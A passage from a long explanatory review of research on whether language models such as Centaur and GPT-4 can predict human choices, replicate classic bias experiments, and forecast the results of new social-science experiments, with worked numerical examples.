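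Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it does use the context. Liu and Ding accept that their results do not invalidate the general approach. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, similarly noted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks, but he thought they had done enough "to shift the burden of proof". Binz and colleagues had not responded to Live Science's questions about the findings when the article was published. The original tests by Binz and colleagues, which used a new story and a third option, partly answer the criticism because patterns specific to one experiment would not have helped Centaur there, although a general habit, such as repeating a choice that was just rewarded, would have.

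A model could predict a person's thirtieth choice very well from the previous 29 and still fail to predict how a new wording would change the first. Forecasting a treatment effect requires the second ability. Centaur's main scores do not separate the two because they are averages over whole sessions.

### Does prediction amount to a theory?

*Centaur: A model without a theory* praises Psych-101 but objects to the larger claims made for Centaur. It argues that the model has not faced severe tests of the effects that matter most to psychological theory, that it lacks basic limits of human cognition, and that predicting behaviour would not explain it even if the model behaved like a person. Critics in a 2025 Science news story pointed out that Centaur can recall more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions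 whether matching behaviour implies matching mechanisms, and calls for careful examination of the training data before interpreting a fine-tuned model's scores. Other specialists were more impressed, including Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, who told The New York Times for *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All* that Centaur was the first model to do all these types of tasks "just like a human subject".

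A model's lack of human mental limits could make it worse at predicting choices as well as explaining them. Some irrational choices happen because people forget a number or skip a calculation. A model can learn the pattern of these choices without having the same limits, but its predictions may then be wrong when an experiment makes the numbers easier or harder to remember.

Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step and give an example of how the model could help. In an earlier experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had each rated good or bad, and some experts were more reliable than others. The researchers asked a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie.

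Written as a formula, this rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. It scored 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur, on a measure that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings, but a more reliable expert had liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies lowered the score to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, with a formula short enough to read and test.

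In this example, Centaur's score is an estimate of how predictable the choices are, and the gap between that score and the formula's shows that the formula is missing something. Centaur has to predict well for this to work, but it doesn't have to think like a person. The argument that prediction is not explanation is therefore a much stronger objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind than to using it to find one.

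### Centaur as the basis for digital twins

Centaur has been less successful with surveys. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, a team based at Columbia Business School (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tried it as the underlying model for digital twins in 19 studies. Centaur was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B but less accurate than the general-purpose model GPT-4.1 (April 2025). The team described its performance as "overall not satisfactory".

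They suggest several reasons. Centaur learned to answer one question at a time, whereas their prompts contained many questions. Their studies may have differed significantly from the experiments in Psych-101. Centaur's training also did not teach it to use descriptions of people. Llama, the model Centaur was built on, may have limited its performance too. The team did not test these explanations separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

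A summary of the person's earlier answers did improve the correlation between Centaur's answers and people's. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 neglects individual differences and want to add information such as age, personality and socioeconomic status. The Columbia result is consistent with *BehaviorBench*, where Centaur ranked near the top at matching distributions and near the bottom at predicting individuals.

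### A model trained only on arithmetic

Centaur was built on Llama, which had already learned from text, and was then trained on millions of human choices. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) instead trained Arithmetic-GPT, a model with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations. One was 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93, which has the same form as a comparison of expected values.

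Other equations resembled the calculations behind choices about delayed payments. A consistent person might multiply a payment's value by 0.99 for each day of delay. Adding the same delay to two payments then never changes which one they prefer. People's choices often fit a different formula better, x / (1 + kt), where x is the payment, t is the delay and k is the person's impatience. If k is 0.08 per day, $60 in five days is worth $42.86, so the person prefers $50 today. If both payments come 30 days later, the $50 is worth $14.71 and the $60 is worth $15.79, so the person prefers to wait for the $60.

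The equations contained no human choices. The researchers entered each problem into the trained model as arithmetic and extracted its *embeddings*, the lists of 320 numbers that its final layer produced for each option and for the difference between them. They then fitted a regression to human choices, using these numbers to predict the share of people choosing each option. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method accounted for in two sets of gambles and two sets of delayed payments.

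| Method | Gambles: choices13k | Gambles: cpc18 | Delayed: gershman20 | Delayed: agrawal23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT | 71% | 66% | 68% | 96% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, equations spoiled | 61% | 34% | 61% | 80% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21% | 28% | 11% | 21% |
| Llama-3-70B, asked in words | 14% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama-3-70B, embeddings from the same text | 66% | 56% | 67% | 98% |
| Prospect theory or the delay formula | 52% | 54% | 53% | 36% |
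| Neural network trained on the choices | 83% | 98% | 61% | 94% |

The regression had up to 960 numbers and prospect theory had a handful of parameters, so some advantage in fit is unsurprising. But the untrained model supplied just as many numbers and did far worse, so most of the result depends on training. Learning correct arithmetic matters less. When the researchers removed the answers from the equations and scrambled the signs, the figure fell by only about 9 percentage points for choices13k, although it fell by 32 for cpc18.

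Zhu, Yan and Griffiths also gave the main version realistic numbers. Its probabilities followed the frequencies of English phrases about chance, and its amounts followed debits from UK bank accounts. Compared with evenly spread numbers, these improved the fit to choices13k by only 1.5 points but changed the embeddings more noticeably. With realistic numbers, probabilities near 50% had similar embeddings, much as people treat them as similar, and the best-fitting prospect-theory curve had a parameter of 0.58, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 0.61 for gains. The researchers think this suggests that errors in calculating expected value could explain much of people's irrationality, but they caution that language models do not directly model human thought processes.

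When Llama-3-70B (2024) was asked which gamble it would take, its answers accounted for 14% of the variation in choices13k, but a regression on its embeddings accounted for 66%. Much of the information needed to predict people's choices was already in the model and did not show up in its answers. This may be why fine-tuning improved Centaur's predictions so much while adding only 0.15% to Llama's parameters.

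### Fine-tuning against behavioural theory

Marantz and Plonsky, at the Technion in Israel, also tested whether behavioural theory helps predict choices between gambles described in words. They took 1,000 pairs of numerical gambles and had a language model describe each option without mentioning its payoffs or probabilities. About 31 people chose between the options in each pair, for a bonus that depended on the underlying gamble.

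The theory they used was BEAST, in which people choose partly by expected value and partly by imagining a few possible outcomes, with certain biases. It reproduces 14 known departures from rational choice and has won two forecasting competitions. They added it to language models in several ways, including the ten personalities described earlier, but none improved the predictions. Adding 20,000 choices generated by BEAST to GPT-4o's fine-tuning data raised its error slightly, from 0.0121 to 0.0123, whereas adding real choices between numerical gambles lowered it to 0.0110. The error was 0.0395 when a language model rated each description on features from BEAST, such as which option had the better worst case, and a separate program made predictions from those ratings.

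An error of 0.0110 is close to the lowest possible, because with 31 people per problem, chance differences in who took part account for up to about 0.008 of it.

When the gambles had numbers, the order reversed, and the theory-based model did slightly better. On 104 problems from choices13k, a version of BEAST combined with machine learning had an error of 0.0094, compared with 0.0104 for a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Both identified the more popular option 89% of the time. The difference and the test are both small, so this is weak evidence that theory predicts better whenever numbers are available. The results for gambles described in words are clearer, but they concern only one theory, and converting the text into BEAST's terms may have lost whatever made the theory useful.

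### Whether larger models predict people better

Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur based on Llama 3.1 8B, did well on tasks close to its training data but generalised less reliably. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, July 2026) tested much more thoroughly whether model size helps.

The researchers evaluated 85 models with the same architecture and the same source of web text, but different sizes and amounts of training. Training each model took between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations, far fewer than commercial models require. Each model predicted choices in Psych-101, answers to the World Values Survey, and what participants in a long-running American study would report in 2019 given their earlier answers. For each task, they fitted a straight line between the logarithm of computing power and the logarithm of prediction error. The line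 explained 97% of the variation for Psych-101, 88% for the American study and 85% for the values survey. None of these models was trained specifically to predict people, so they evidently learned some of this skill from ordinary web text.

To find out what lower error would mean in practice, they tested 35 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters and related each model's error to its accuracy. The benefits varied widely:

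- Bandits with stable, unrelated payoffs improved most consistently. In one of them, the best model predicted 72% of choices, and the researchers estimate that reaching 90% would take about 40 times more computing power.
- Survey predictions tracked general ability closely for Canada and hardly at all for Pakistan or Myanmar. The relationship was stronger for places whose cities appeared more often in a sample of the training text.
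- Predictions of people's later lives improved slowly. The best model reached 65% accuracy, and another 5 percentage points would take over 1,000 times more computing power.
- At least a third of the Psych-101 tasks showed little prospect of improvement. They included a bandit with related payoffs, where error did not fall at all, and gambles that test people's aversion to risk.

Fine-tuning did not fix the problem on most of the weak tasks. Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on part of Psych-101. Larger models did significantly better than smaller ones on two tasks where performance had already improved with computing power. Size made a significant difference on only one of five weak tasks, which involved people with different attitudes to delayed rewards.

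Models may improve little on gambles because accuracy has a ceiling, not because they misunderstand risk. People disagree about the same gamble, which limits how accurate predictions can be, and the researchers point out that a person's attitude to risk can change from one session to the next, which lowers the limit further. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that making models larger will, by itself, fix the errors on gambles described earlier.

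The estimates of future accuracy are rougher than the fitted lines. For Myanmar, Ziems and colleagues calculate that 83 times more computing power could bring the survey error close to zero. This assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by a fixed amount. If each increase instead reduced it by a fixed percentage, as in the relationship they state at the outset, the same slope would leave about a third of the error. They describe their projections as indications of magnitude. *SimBench* found diminishing returns among larger models. Ziems and colleagues also tested only base models, which have not had the further training that makes a chatbot, and they do not expect computing power alone to determine how well the leading reasoning models simulate people.

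## Classic bias experiments repeated on language models

Psychologists first found many biases through short experiments, in which they gave two groups of people different versions of a question and compared the answers. Researchers can put the same questions to a language model, and the results are often taken to indicate both whether the model shows the bias itself and whether its answers predict how strongly people show it.

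A model can show the same bias as people and still predict their choices poorly. In the pair of gambles described at the start, the share of people choosing the $30 option was 36 percentage points lower at low odds than at high odds. A model that always took the $30 at high odds and never at low odds would show the same bias, but as a forecast of people's choices it would overstate the drop by 64 points. A model can also choose rationally itself and still predict that most people will not.

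### Preferences and beliefs in models from 2022 to 2024

Bini, Cong and colleagues put 16 classic questions to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, 100 times each (*Behavioral Economics of AI*, 2025, revised January 2026). Six questions test preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten test beliefs, such as estimates of probability. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human departure from rationality) or other.

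In the first part of one preference task, you have been given $1,000 and must choose between a sure gain of $500 and a coin toss that wins $1,000 or nothing. In the second part, you have been given $2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of $500 and a coin toss that loses $1,000 or nothing. Both sure options leave you $1,500 richer, and both coin tosses leave you either $1,000 or $2,000 richer. Expected utility depends on final wealth, so a cautious person should take the sure option both times. Most people take the sure gain in the first part but choose the coin toss in the second.

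Prospect theory explains the switch because it values gains and losses separately from final wealth. With the exponent of 0.88 given earlier, $1,000 counts only 1.84 times as much as $500. A 50% chance of winning $1,000 is therefore worth 0.92 times as much as a sure $500, so the sure gain is better. By the same calculation, a 50% chance of losing $1,000 is 0.92 times as bad as a sure loss of $500, so the gamble is better.

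One of the belief tasks describes two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asks which recorded more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The answer is the smaller hospital, because the share of boys varies more when there are fewer births. The chance of such a day is about 15% at the small hospital and 7% at the large one, or roughly 55 days a year against 25. People tend to answer that the numbers were about the same.

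| Share of 100 answers | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude 3 Opus (2024) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Llama 3 70B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses: human-like | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gains and losses: rational | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Hospitals: human-like | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hospitals: rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

Results on the other questions were similar but less consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three each. Gemini gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude to eight each, and Llama to five.

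Both tendencies were stronger in newer and larger models. Compared with the previous generation, the newer large models were 23 percentage points less likely to answer preference questions rationally and 41 points more likely to answer belief questions rationally. Compared with smaller models of the same generation, the differences were 33 and 24 points. Larger models also gave more human-like answers to preference questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. There were only six preference questions, so one or two of them can change the preference averages a lot.

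Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback teaches larger models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find the statistically correct answer. They did not test either explanation. The trend toward human preferences may have stopped with the reasoning models of 2025, which tended to choose by expected value in the earlier tests with gambles.

Even the human-like answers would make poor forecasts, because people disagree, while in most cases a model gave the same type of answer all 100 times. The models also did not show an important human bias, the tendency to give too much weight to small probabilities. People tend to choose a 0.1% chance of $5,000 over a sure $5, but they prefer a sure loss of $5 to a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000. None of the four models in the table produced this pattern in any of its 100 attempts.

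On questions about beliefs, a more capable model can be a less accurate stand-in for people. For example, using GPT-4's own answers to the hospital question as a forecast would lead to the conclusion that everyone gets it right. The researchers did not ask the models what other people would answer. The closest they came was telling the models to think of themselves as real-world retail investors. This reduced the share of rational answers to preference questions by about 4 points but did not significantly increase the share of human-like answers.

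### Replicating 156 experiments

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, tested a much wider range of effects by repeating 156 psychology and management experiments on GPT-4 (2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and DeepSeek v3 (2024). In each original experiment, people read about an imaginary situation and said how they would respond. The experiments test whether models can predict treatment effects, though they were not chosen for irrationality.

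Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions replicated. A main effect is the average effect of one change, such as an apology from a manager. In an interaction, the size of that effect depends on something else. For example, the apology might help a new manager more than an established one. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) points out that interactions are harder to replicate with people too, partly because detecting them takes more data. Interactions matter to anyone who wants to know which people a message will affect, or under what conditions.

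The simulated effects were also too large. Cui and colleagues measured effects using Fisher's Z, a transformed correlation that puts different experiments on the same scale, and the models' values were two to three times the human ones. For example, if a change in the scenario has a correlation of 0.20 with people's responses, doubling or tripling Fisher's Z raises the correlation to 0.38 or 0.54. The change would then appear to explain 15% or 29% of the variation in responses instead of 4%.

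Part of this inflation probably comes from under-dispersion, where simulated answers vary less than real people's. Researchers usually standardise an effect by dividing the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within them. If the spread is half as large as it should be, the standardised effect doubles, even when the predicted difference is correct. The narrow spread reported earlier for general-purpose models in *BehaviorBench* would on its own multiply effects by 1.4 to 1.9, but this is only a rough guide because those were other models and other tasks. In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Ning Li, one of the researchers, attributes the inflation to both too little variation within groups and overly large differences between them.

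More worryingly, the models produced a significant effect 68% to 83% of the time when the original experiments had found none. Suppose a company tests 100 ideas, half of which would affect people. At the middle of the published ranges, simulation would report effects for about 38 of the 50 effective ideas and about 38 of the 50 ineffective ones, so a significant result would be almost useless for telling the two groups apart. The real false-alarm rate is probably lower, because some of the human experiments will have missed real effects by chance or through noisy data. The direction of an effect is more informative, because it matched the human direction about 80% of the time, according to Tsinghua University.

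Replication rates were significantly lower for experiments about race, gender and ethics. Li says the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms, and attributes this to safeguards added by their developers. If that is right, the models' answers on these subjects are closer to what people should say than to their actual answers.

A more recent benchmark gives one score for agreement on whether an effect exists and another for agreement on its size. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 human studies, including Tversky and Kahneman's work on framing, and ran them on ten models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. They tried four ways of describing the participant to each model.

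Their measure of agreement on whether an effect exists, and in which direction, allows for uncertainty in both the human and simulated data. Scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, where 1 is complete agreement. For effect size, they used 1 − (mean squared error / V), where V is the error expected if the simulated effects were unrelated to the human ones. These scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.29, so even the best simulation's error was only 29% below V. Most of the ten models are small or inexpensive, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

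The size of the human effect also varies between studies. For framing, the benchmark lists a standardised effect of 1.05 from the 1981 paper but 0.31 from a 1998 meta-analysis of many experiments. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments differed and the measures were slightly different. But a model that correctly predicted the effect in a typical framing experiment could still score badly when compared with the 1981 figure.

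### Jam as a luxury or a staple

A model can also predict the direction of an effect correctly for the wrong reason. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) looked for this by giving about 140,000 product choices to models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Each question offers a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Before choosing, the shopper mentions something suggesting either pleasure, such as having earned a small treat, or practicality, such as making an ordinary purchase.

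All 12 models chose the premium product more often after a pleasure cue than after a practical one, as human shoppers do. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose it. The treat had the largest effect, and paying by gift card rather than from a bank account had the smallest.

The researchers compared the models with a theory of human choice that Shleifer helped develop. According to the theory, a shopper first decides what kind of purchase they are making, based on similar past purchases. Jam in an organic farm shop seems like a luxury, while jam in a convenience store seems like a staple. The shopper then values each jar as (quality weight × quality) − (price weight × price). Seeing jam as a luxury raises the weight on quality relative to the weight on price.

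Suppose the fancy jar is 4 points better in quality than the standard jar and costs $3 more. A practical shopper gives quality a weight of 0.5 and price a weight of 1, so the fancy jar scores 2 − 3 = −1 relative to the standard one, and the shopper buys the standard jar. A pleasure cue raises the weight on quality to 1 and lowers the weight on price to 0.5. The fancy jar now scores 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so the shopper buys it.

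Now imagine a model that keeps the practical weights and simply adds 2 points to the fancy jar whenever the prompt mentions pleasure. At a price difference of $3 it makes the same choices as the human shopper. At $7 it does not:

| Extra cost of the fancy jar | Practical cue | Pleasure cue changes the weights | Pleasure cue adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | −1: standard | +2.5: fancy | +1: fancy |
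| $7 | −5: standard | +0.5: fancy | −3: standard |

A model that reaches the correct answer by a different process than people use may fail in a new setting. For example, a shop that tested the model only at the first price would conclude that it predicted customers' choices well, and would then wrongly expect them to abandon the fancy jar at the higher price.

To tell the two processes apart, the researchers raised the premium product's price in ten steps, up to double, and separately varied its quality. They then fitted this equation for each model, once for price and once for quality:

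preference for premium = βH × pleasure + βR × log r + βHR × pleasure × log r + controls

The preference is in log-odds. "Pleasure" is 1 after a pleasure cue and 0 after a practical one, and r is either the multiple applied to the premium price or the ratio of the two quality scores. βR is the model's sensitivity to price or quality after a practical cue, and βH is a general shift towards the premium product, like the 2 points above. βHR is the change in sensitivity that the pleasure cue causes, and is used to test the theory.

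The theory predicts a positive βHR for both price and quality. For price, βR is negative because people buy less as prices rise, so a positive βHR brings the total closer to zero. If βR is −4 and βHR is 1, the total is −3, which means weaker sensitivity to price. For quality, βR is positive, so a positive βHR makes the total larger.

This analysis covered ten of the models, because GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash do not provide the necessary probabilities. Five types of cue gave 50 combinations of model and cue. The shift matched the predicted direction for both price and quality in only 26% of combinations, went the wrong way for both in 12%, and matched for just one of the two in the remaining 62%.

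The models did resemble people in some other ways. In the seven smaller models that Sun and colleagues examined further, cues had the largest effect on products that were neither clearly practical nor clearly for pleasure, which fits the idea that the cue helps to classify the purchase. Reasoning before answering did not reduce the effect of the cues in the four Qwen 3 models tested. Reasoning produced the predicted changes in sensitivity in all four, but did so consistently only when the cue explicitly told the model to focus on enjoying the product or on completing the purchase.

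The 26% figure may be too harsh. The theory requires the weight on quality to rise relative to that on price, which can happen even if both rise. A model that became more decisive in general after a pleasure cue would respond more strongly to both price and quality, and so would fail the test. The researchers also did not give the same questions to people, so nobody knows what share of human shoppers would pass, or whether the cues affect people's choices as much as the models'. The study is good evidence that similar choices can come from different sensitivities, but it does not measure how wrong a forecast would be.

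### Recited results

An experiment and its results may already be in a language model's training data, so a successful replication may show only that the model has memorised how participants are supposed to respond. Sun and colleagues largely avoided this problem by writing new product choices, but Bini and colleagues used famous questions. GPT-4 answered the hospital question correctly every time, but failed all 100 times on a less famous question about the same principle. The question was whether 9 draws from an urn of 10 beads or 15 draws from an urn of 100 give a better chance of guessing the more common colour, when both urns have the same proportions and each bead is put back after the draw. The 15 draws are better because there are more of them. The difference in GPT-4's results could be due to memory or to the distracting sizes of the urns.

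One way to test for memorisation is to keep an experiment's structure and change its content. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) did this with GPT models, using a new story in place of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, did this more systematically, comparing a textbook version of each experiment with an altered version that had invented content. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025.

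| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Altered, unnamed | Altered, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Framing | 50% | 2% | 62% | 2% | 79% |
| Anchoring | 49% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 101% |
| Sunk cost | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Conformity is the share of answers that agree with a group that is obviously wrong about a line's length. The framing effect is how much more popular a sure option is when the question describes gains instead of losses. Anchoring is how far an estimate moves towards an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand. The sunk cost effect is the extra willingness to continue a failing project after spending money on it.

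The model showed almost no conformity or framing effects when the experiment wasn't named, but when it was, the effects were mostly larger than in people. Bini and colleagues found something similar when they gave their models a summary of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. Human-like answers were about 20 percentage points more common than when the models were simply told to be rational investors. Mentioning a bias in the prompt may therefore make a model more likely to show it.

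Llama 3.3 70B (2024) showed the clearest sign of memorisation. When Bose named the conformity experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, the model followed the group 46% of the time in the textbook version but only 4% in the altered one. In the framing experiment, by contrast, gpt-oss-120B showed a larger effect with invented content than with the textbook version, which it could not have done by repeating a remembered figure. It may instead have learned the general rule that people in framing experiments avoid risk when choices are described as gains and seek it when they are described as losses.

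A less worrying explanation for the anchoring result is that the model knew the answers to the textbook questions, so it ignored the anchor. The altered questions asked about invented quantities, so the anchor was the only information it had. People usually know a little about the quantity and move part of the way toward the anchor, and neither version tested that situation. The study is also small and the work of one independent researcher. Most of its results come from a single model, and each altered version used only one scenario, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

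Changing the wording of a question can also test whether a model responds to its meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models did not react as people do to small wording changes that altered a question's meaning. The models may have repeated a familiar answer, or they may have misinterpreted the new version.

A model that can describe an effect will not necessarily reproduce it. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), researchers asked GLM-5.3 to describe a social effect and then put its description into the prompt for a simulation of that effect. The model's replication score rose only from 0.453 to 0.520. Adding background material on the classic studies did not help.

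Memorization alone also poorly explains the results of the replication by Cui and colleagues. Models reciting published results would have reproduced the null findings and the effect sizes, but the tested models reproduced neither. They may instead have learned that published experiments usually find the effect the researchers were looking for. That would explain why their responses often showed effects in the right direction, but also often showed effects where the original studies had found none.

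The 156 experiments are now less useful for testing new models, because some models have trained on them. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) uses 63 of them as training data. Altered versions avoid exact repetition, but a model may still recognise the pattern. The safest tests use experiments whose results were unpublished at the model's training-data cutoff. Researchers have begun to collect forecasts for such experiments.

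## Forecasting the results of new experiments

In 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer published a study in *Nature* that tested how well GPT-4 (2023) could forecast the results of 70 survey experiments. The experiments used nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects in total. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, meaning they filed their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only the comparisons that worked. Many of the experiments appeared after GPT-4's training cutoff, so their results could not have been in its training data.

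### From personas to a predicted effect

The researchers gave GPT-4 a persona, typically a list of characteristics such as age, gender and education. They also gave it the text that participants in one condition had read and the survey question, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for a set of personas meant to represent the American population and averaged the answers. They did the same for the other conditions, then subtracted one condition's average from another's to predict the treatment effect.

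Suppose an experiment tests whether a short message raises support for a tax, rated from 0 to 100. The simulated respondents average 58 after a neutral text and 64 after the message, while real people average 45 and 48. The simulated averages are 13 and 16 points too high, but the predicted effect of 6 points is only 3 points too high.

The predicted effects in the *Nature* study correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.85 using an earlier version of the archive, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. At that correlation, the forecasts, once rescaled, account for 72% of the variation in the real effects.

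GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. These are harder to match than a typical person's guess, because averaging many people's guesses cancels out much of their individual error. GPT-4 also matched a pool of 119 experts in forecasting one large study of emotions, as Lippert, Dreber and colleagues found in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024).

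Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, wrote in The Conversation that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human forecasts in the *Nature* study gave better predictions than either alone. Averaging two equally good forecasts multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The error falls by a quarter if ρ is 0.5 and doesn't fall if the two forecasters make identical mistakes. The improvement suggests that GPT-4 and people are wrong about partly different experiments.

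The correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff. In the 2024 version, it was 0.90 for these studies, slightly above the figure for the whole archive. GPT-4 cannot have memorized these results, though its training data may well have included similar experiments. Human experts also use past results to predict new ones, and this is a legitimate way to forecast, but the forecasts may be worse for an experiment unlike any before it.

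Prominent open-weight models also produced forecasts that correlated highly with the real effects. Anyone can download and run these models to check the work, but a company can change or withdraw a model like GPT-4 at any time, which would prevent other researchers from repeating the test. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, so its results are weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

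Accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups, though Bickley notes that it was somewhat better for white and Republican participants. However, a model can be accurate within each group without predicting how the groups differ. If a message moves women by 3 points and men by 4, a model that predicts 3.5 for everyone will be nearly right about both groups but useless for deciding which group to send the message to. That decision requires predicting an interaction, and the models that Cui and colleagues tested predicted interactions less reliably than main effects.

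### Right order, wrong size

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, an error that correlation doesn't measure. The invented example below has five messages, with effects in points on a 100-point scale.

| Message | A | B | C | D | E | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Forecast | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 10.6 |
| Forecast, halved | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 0.1 |
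| No effect for any message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.0 |

The forecast ranks the messages correctly and has a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects, but its squared error is barely lower than that of predicting no effect for every message. If each forecast were exactly double the real effect, the two errors would be equal. An organisation can use the forecast as it stands to choose the best message, E, but would overestimate E's benefit by a factor of two when deciding whether it is worth the cost.

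Researchers planning an experiment face a worse problem, because the sample they need is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. An experiment needs about 15.7 × (σ/δ)² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ is the effect. If σ is 25 points, the forecast of 10 points for message E leads to a plan with 98 people per group, but detecting the real effect of 5 points requires 392.

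With only 98 people per group, the experiment has a 29% chance of detecting the effect. If it does, it will overstate the effect's size, because an estimate must be at least 7 points to be significant in a sample this small. Significant estimates would average about 9 points, so a researcher who obtained one might conclude that the model's mistaken forecast of 10 was right.

Halving every forecast would fix the example and probably have helped with the *Nature* archive, but the right multiplier varies with the setting. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (August 2026) describes a case in which the forecasts were too small. An A/B test shows different versions of something to randomly chosen users and compares how they respond. The dataset covered thousands of such tests of news headlines, and the researchers asked gpt-4o-mini (2024) what share of typical users would click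 on each headline. The differences between its answers were only 39% as large as the real effect, and halving them would have reduced that to about 20%. Someone who used the original forecasts to plan an experiment would have recruited 6.6 times as many people as necessary.

The two tests differ in too many ways to show why one produced overestimates and the other underestimates. A model may overestimate a message's effect because it processes every word, while many survey participants skim. With headlines, the model had to estimate each version's click rate separately, and may have given similar figures for any plausible headline. A forecaster can find the right multiplier only by comparing forecasts with human results from the same kind of experiment.

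### Many treatments aimed at one outcome

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested language model forecasts on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy compares many treatments aimed at the same outcome, such as dozens of messages encouraging vaccination. The forecasts correlated less strongly with the measured effects than in the main archive, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

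Much of the drop is to be expected from how megastudies work. The main archive mixes unrelated experiments, some with large effects and others with almost none, so a forecaster can get a high correlation by telling strong treatments from weak ones. In a megastudy, every treatment is a serious attempt at the same goal, and the real effects are often similar in size.

This penalty can be calculated if the forecaster's errors are unrelated to the real effects. The correlation is then s/√(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the real effects and e that of the errors. Suppose e is 2 points in both settings. The correlation is 0.89 if the real effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, but only 0.45 if they have one of 1 point, even though the forecaster predicts each effect equally well. Chance variation in who took part lowers the correlation further, because forecasts are compared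 with measured effects, which differ a little from the true ones. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the megastudy correlation falls from 0.45 to 0.37, while the other barely changes.

The experts' similar performance supports this explanation. If the model lacked some insight into persuasive messages, people who design them for a living should have clearly beaten it.

Forecasts that correlate only weakly with the true effects can still help an organisation choose a better message. Suppose 20 messages have effects that average 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing a message at random gives an expected effect of 3 points. Choosing the one with the highest forecast gives about 3.8 points if the forecasts have a correlation of 0.45 with the true effects, and perfect forecasts would give about 4.9. The forecasts cost almost nothing, and if the organisation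 then tests its top few choices on real people, it can gain some of the remaining 1.1 points.

Forecasting new experiments is close to how researchers might use the forecasts in practice. Ashokkumar and colleagues surveyed 460 social scientists about probable uses and risks. The team also used its archives to assess three uses, which were pilot testing, selecting interventions and identifying published effects that need replication. It assessed one misuse, picking out social media posts likely to discourage vaccination.

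### Experiments outside the survey

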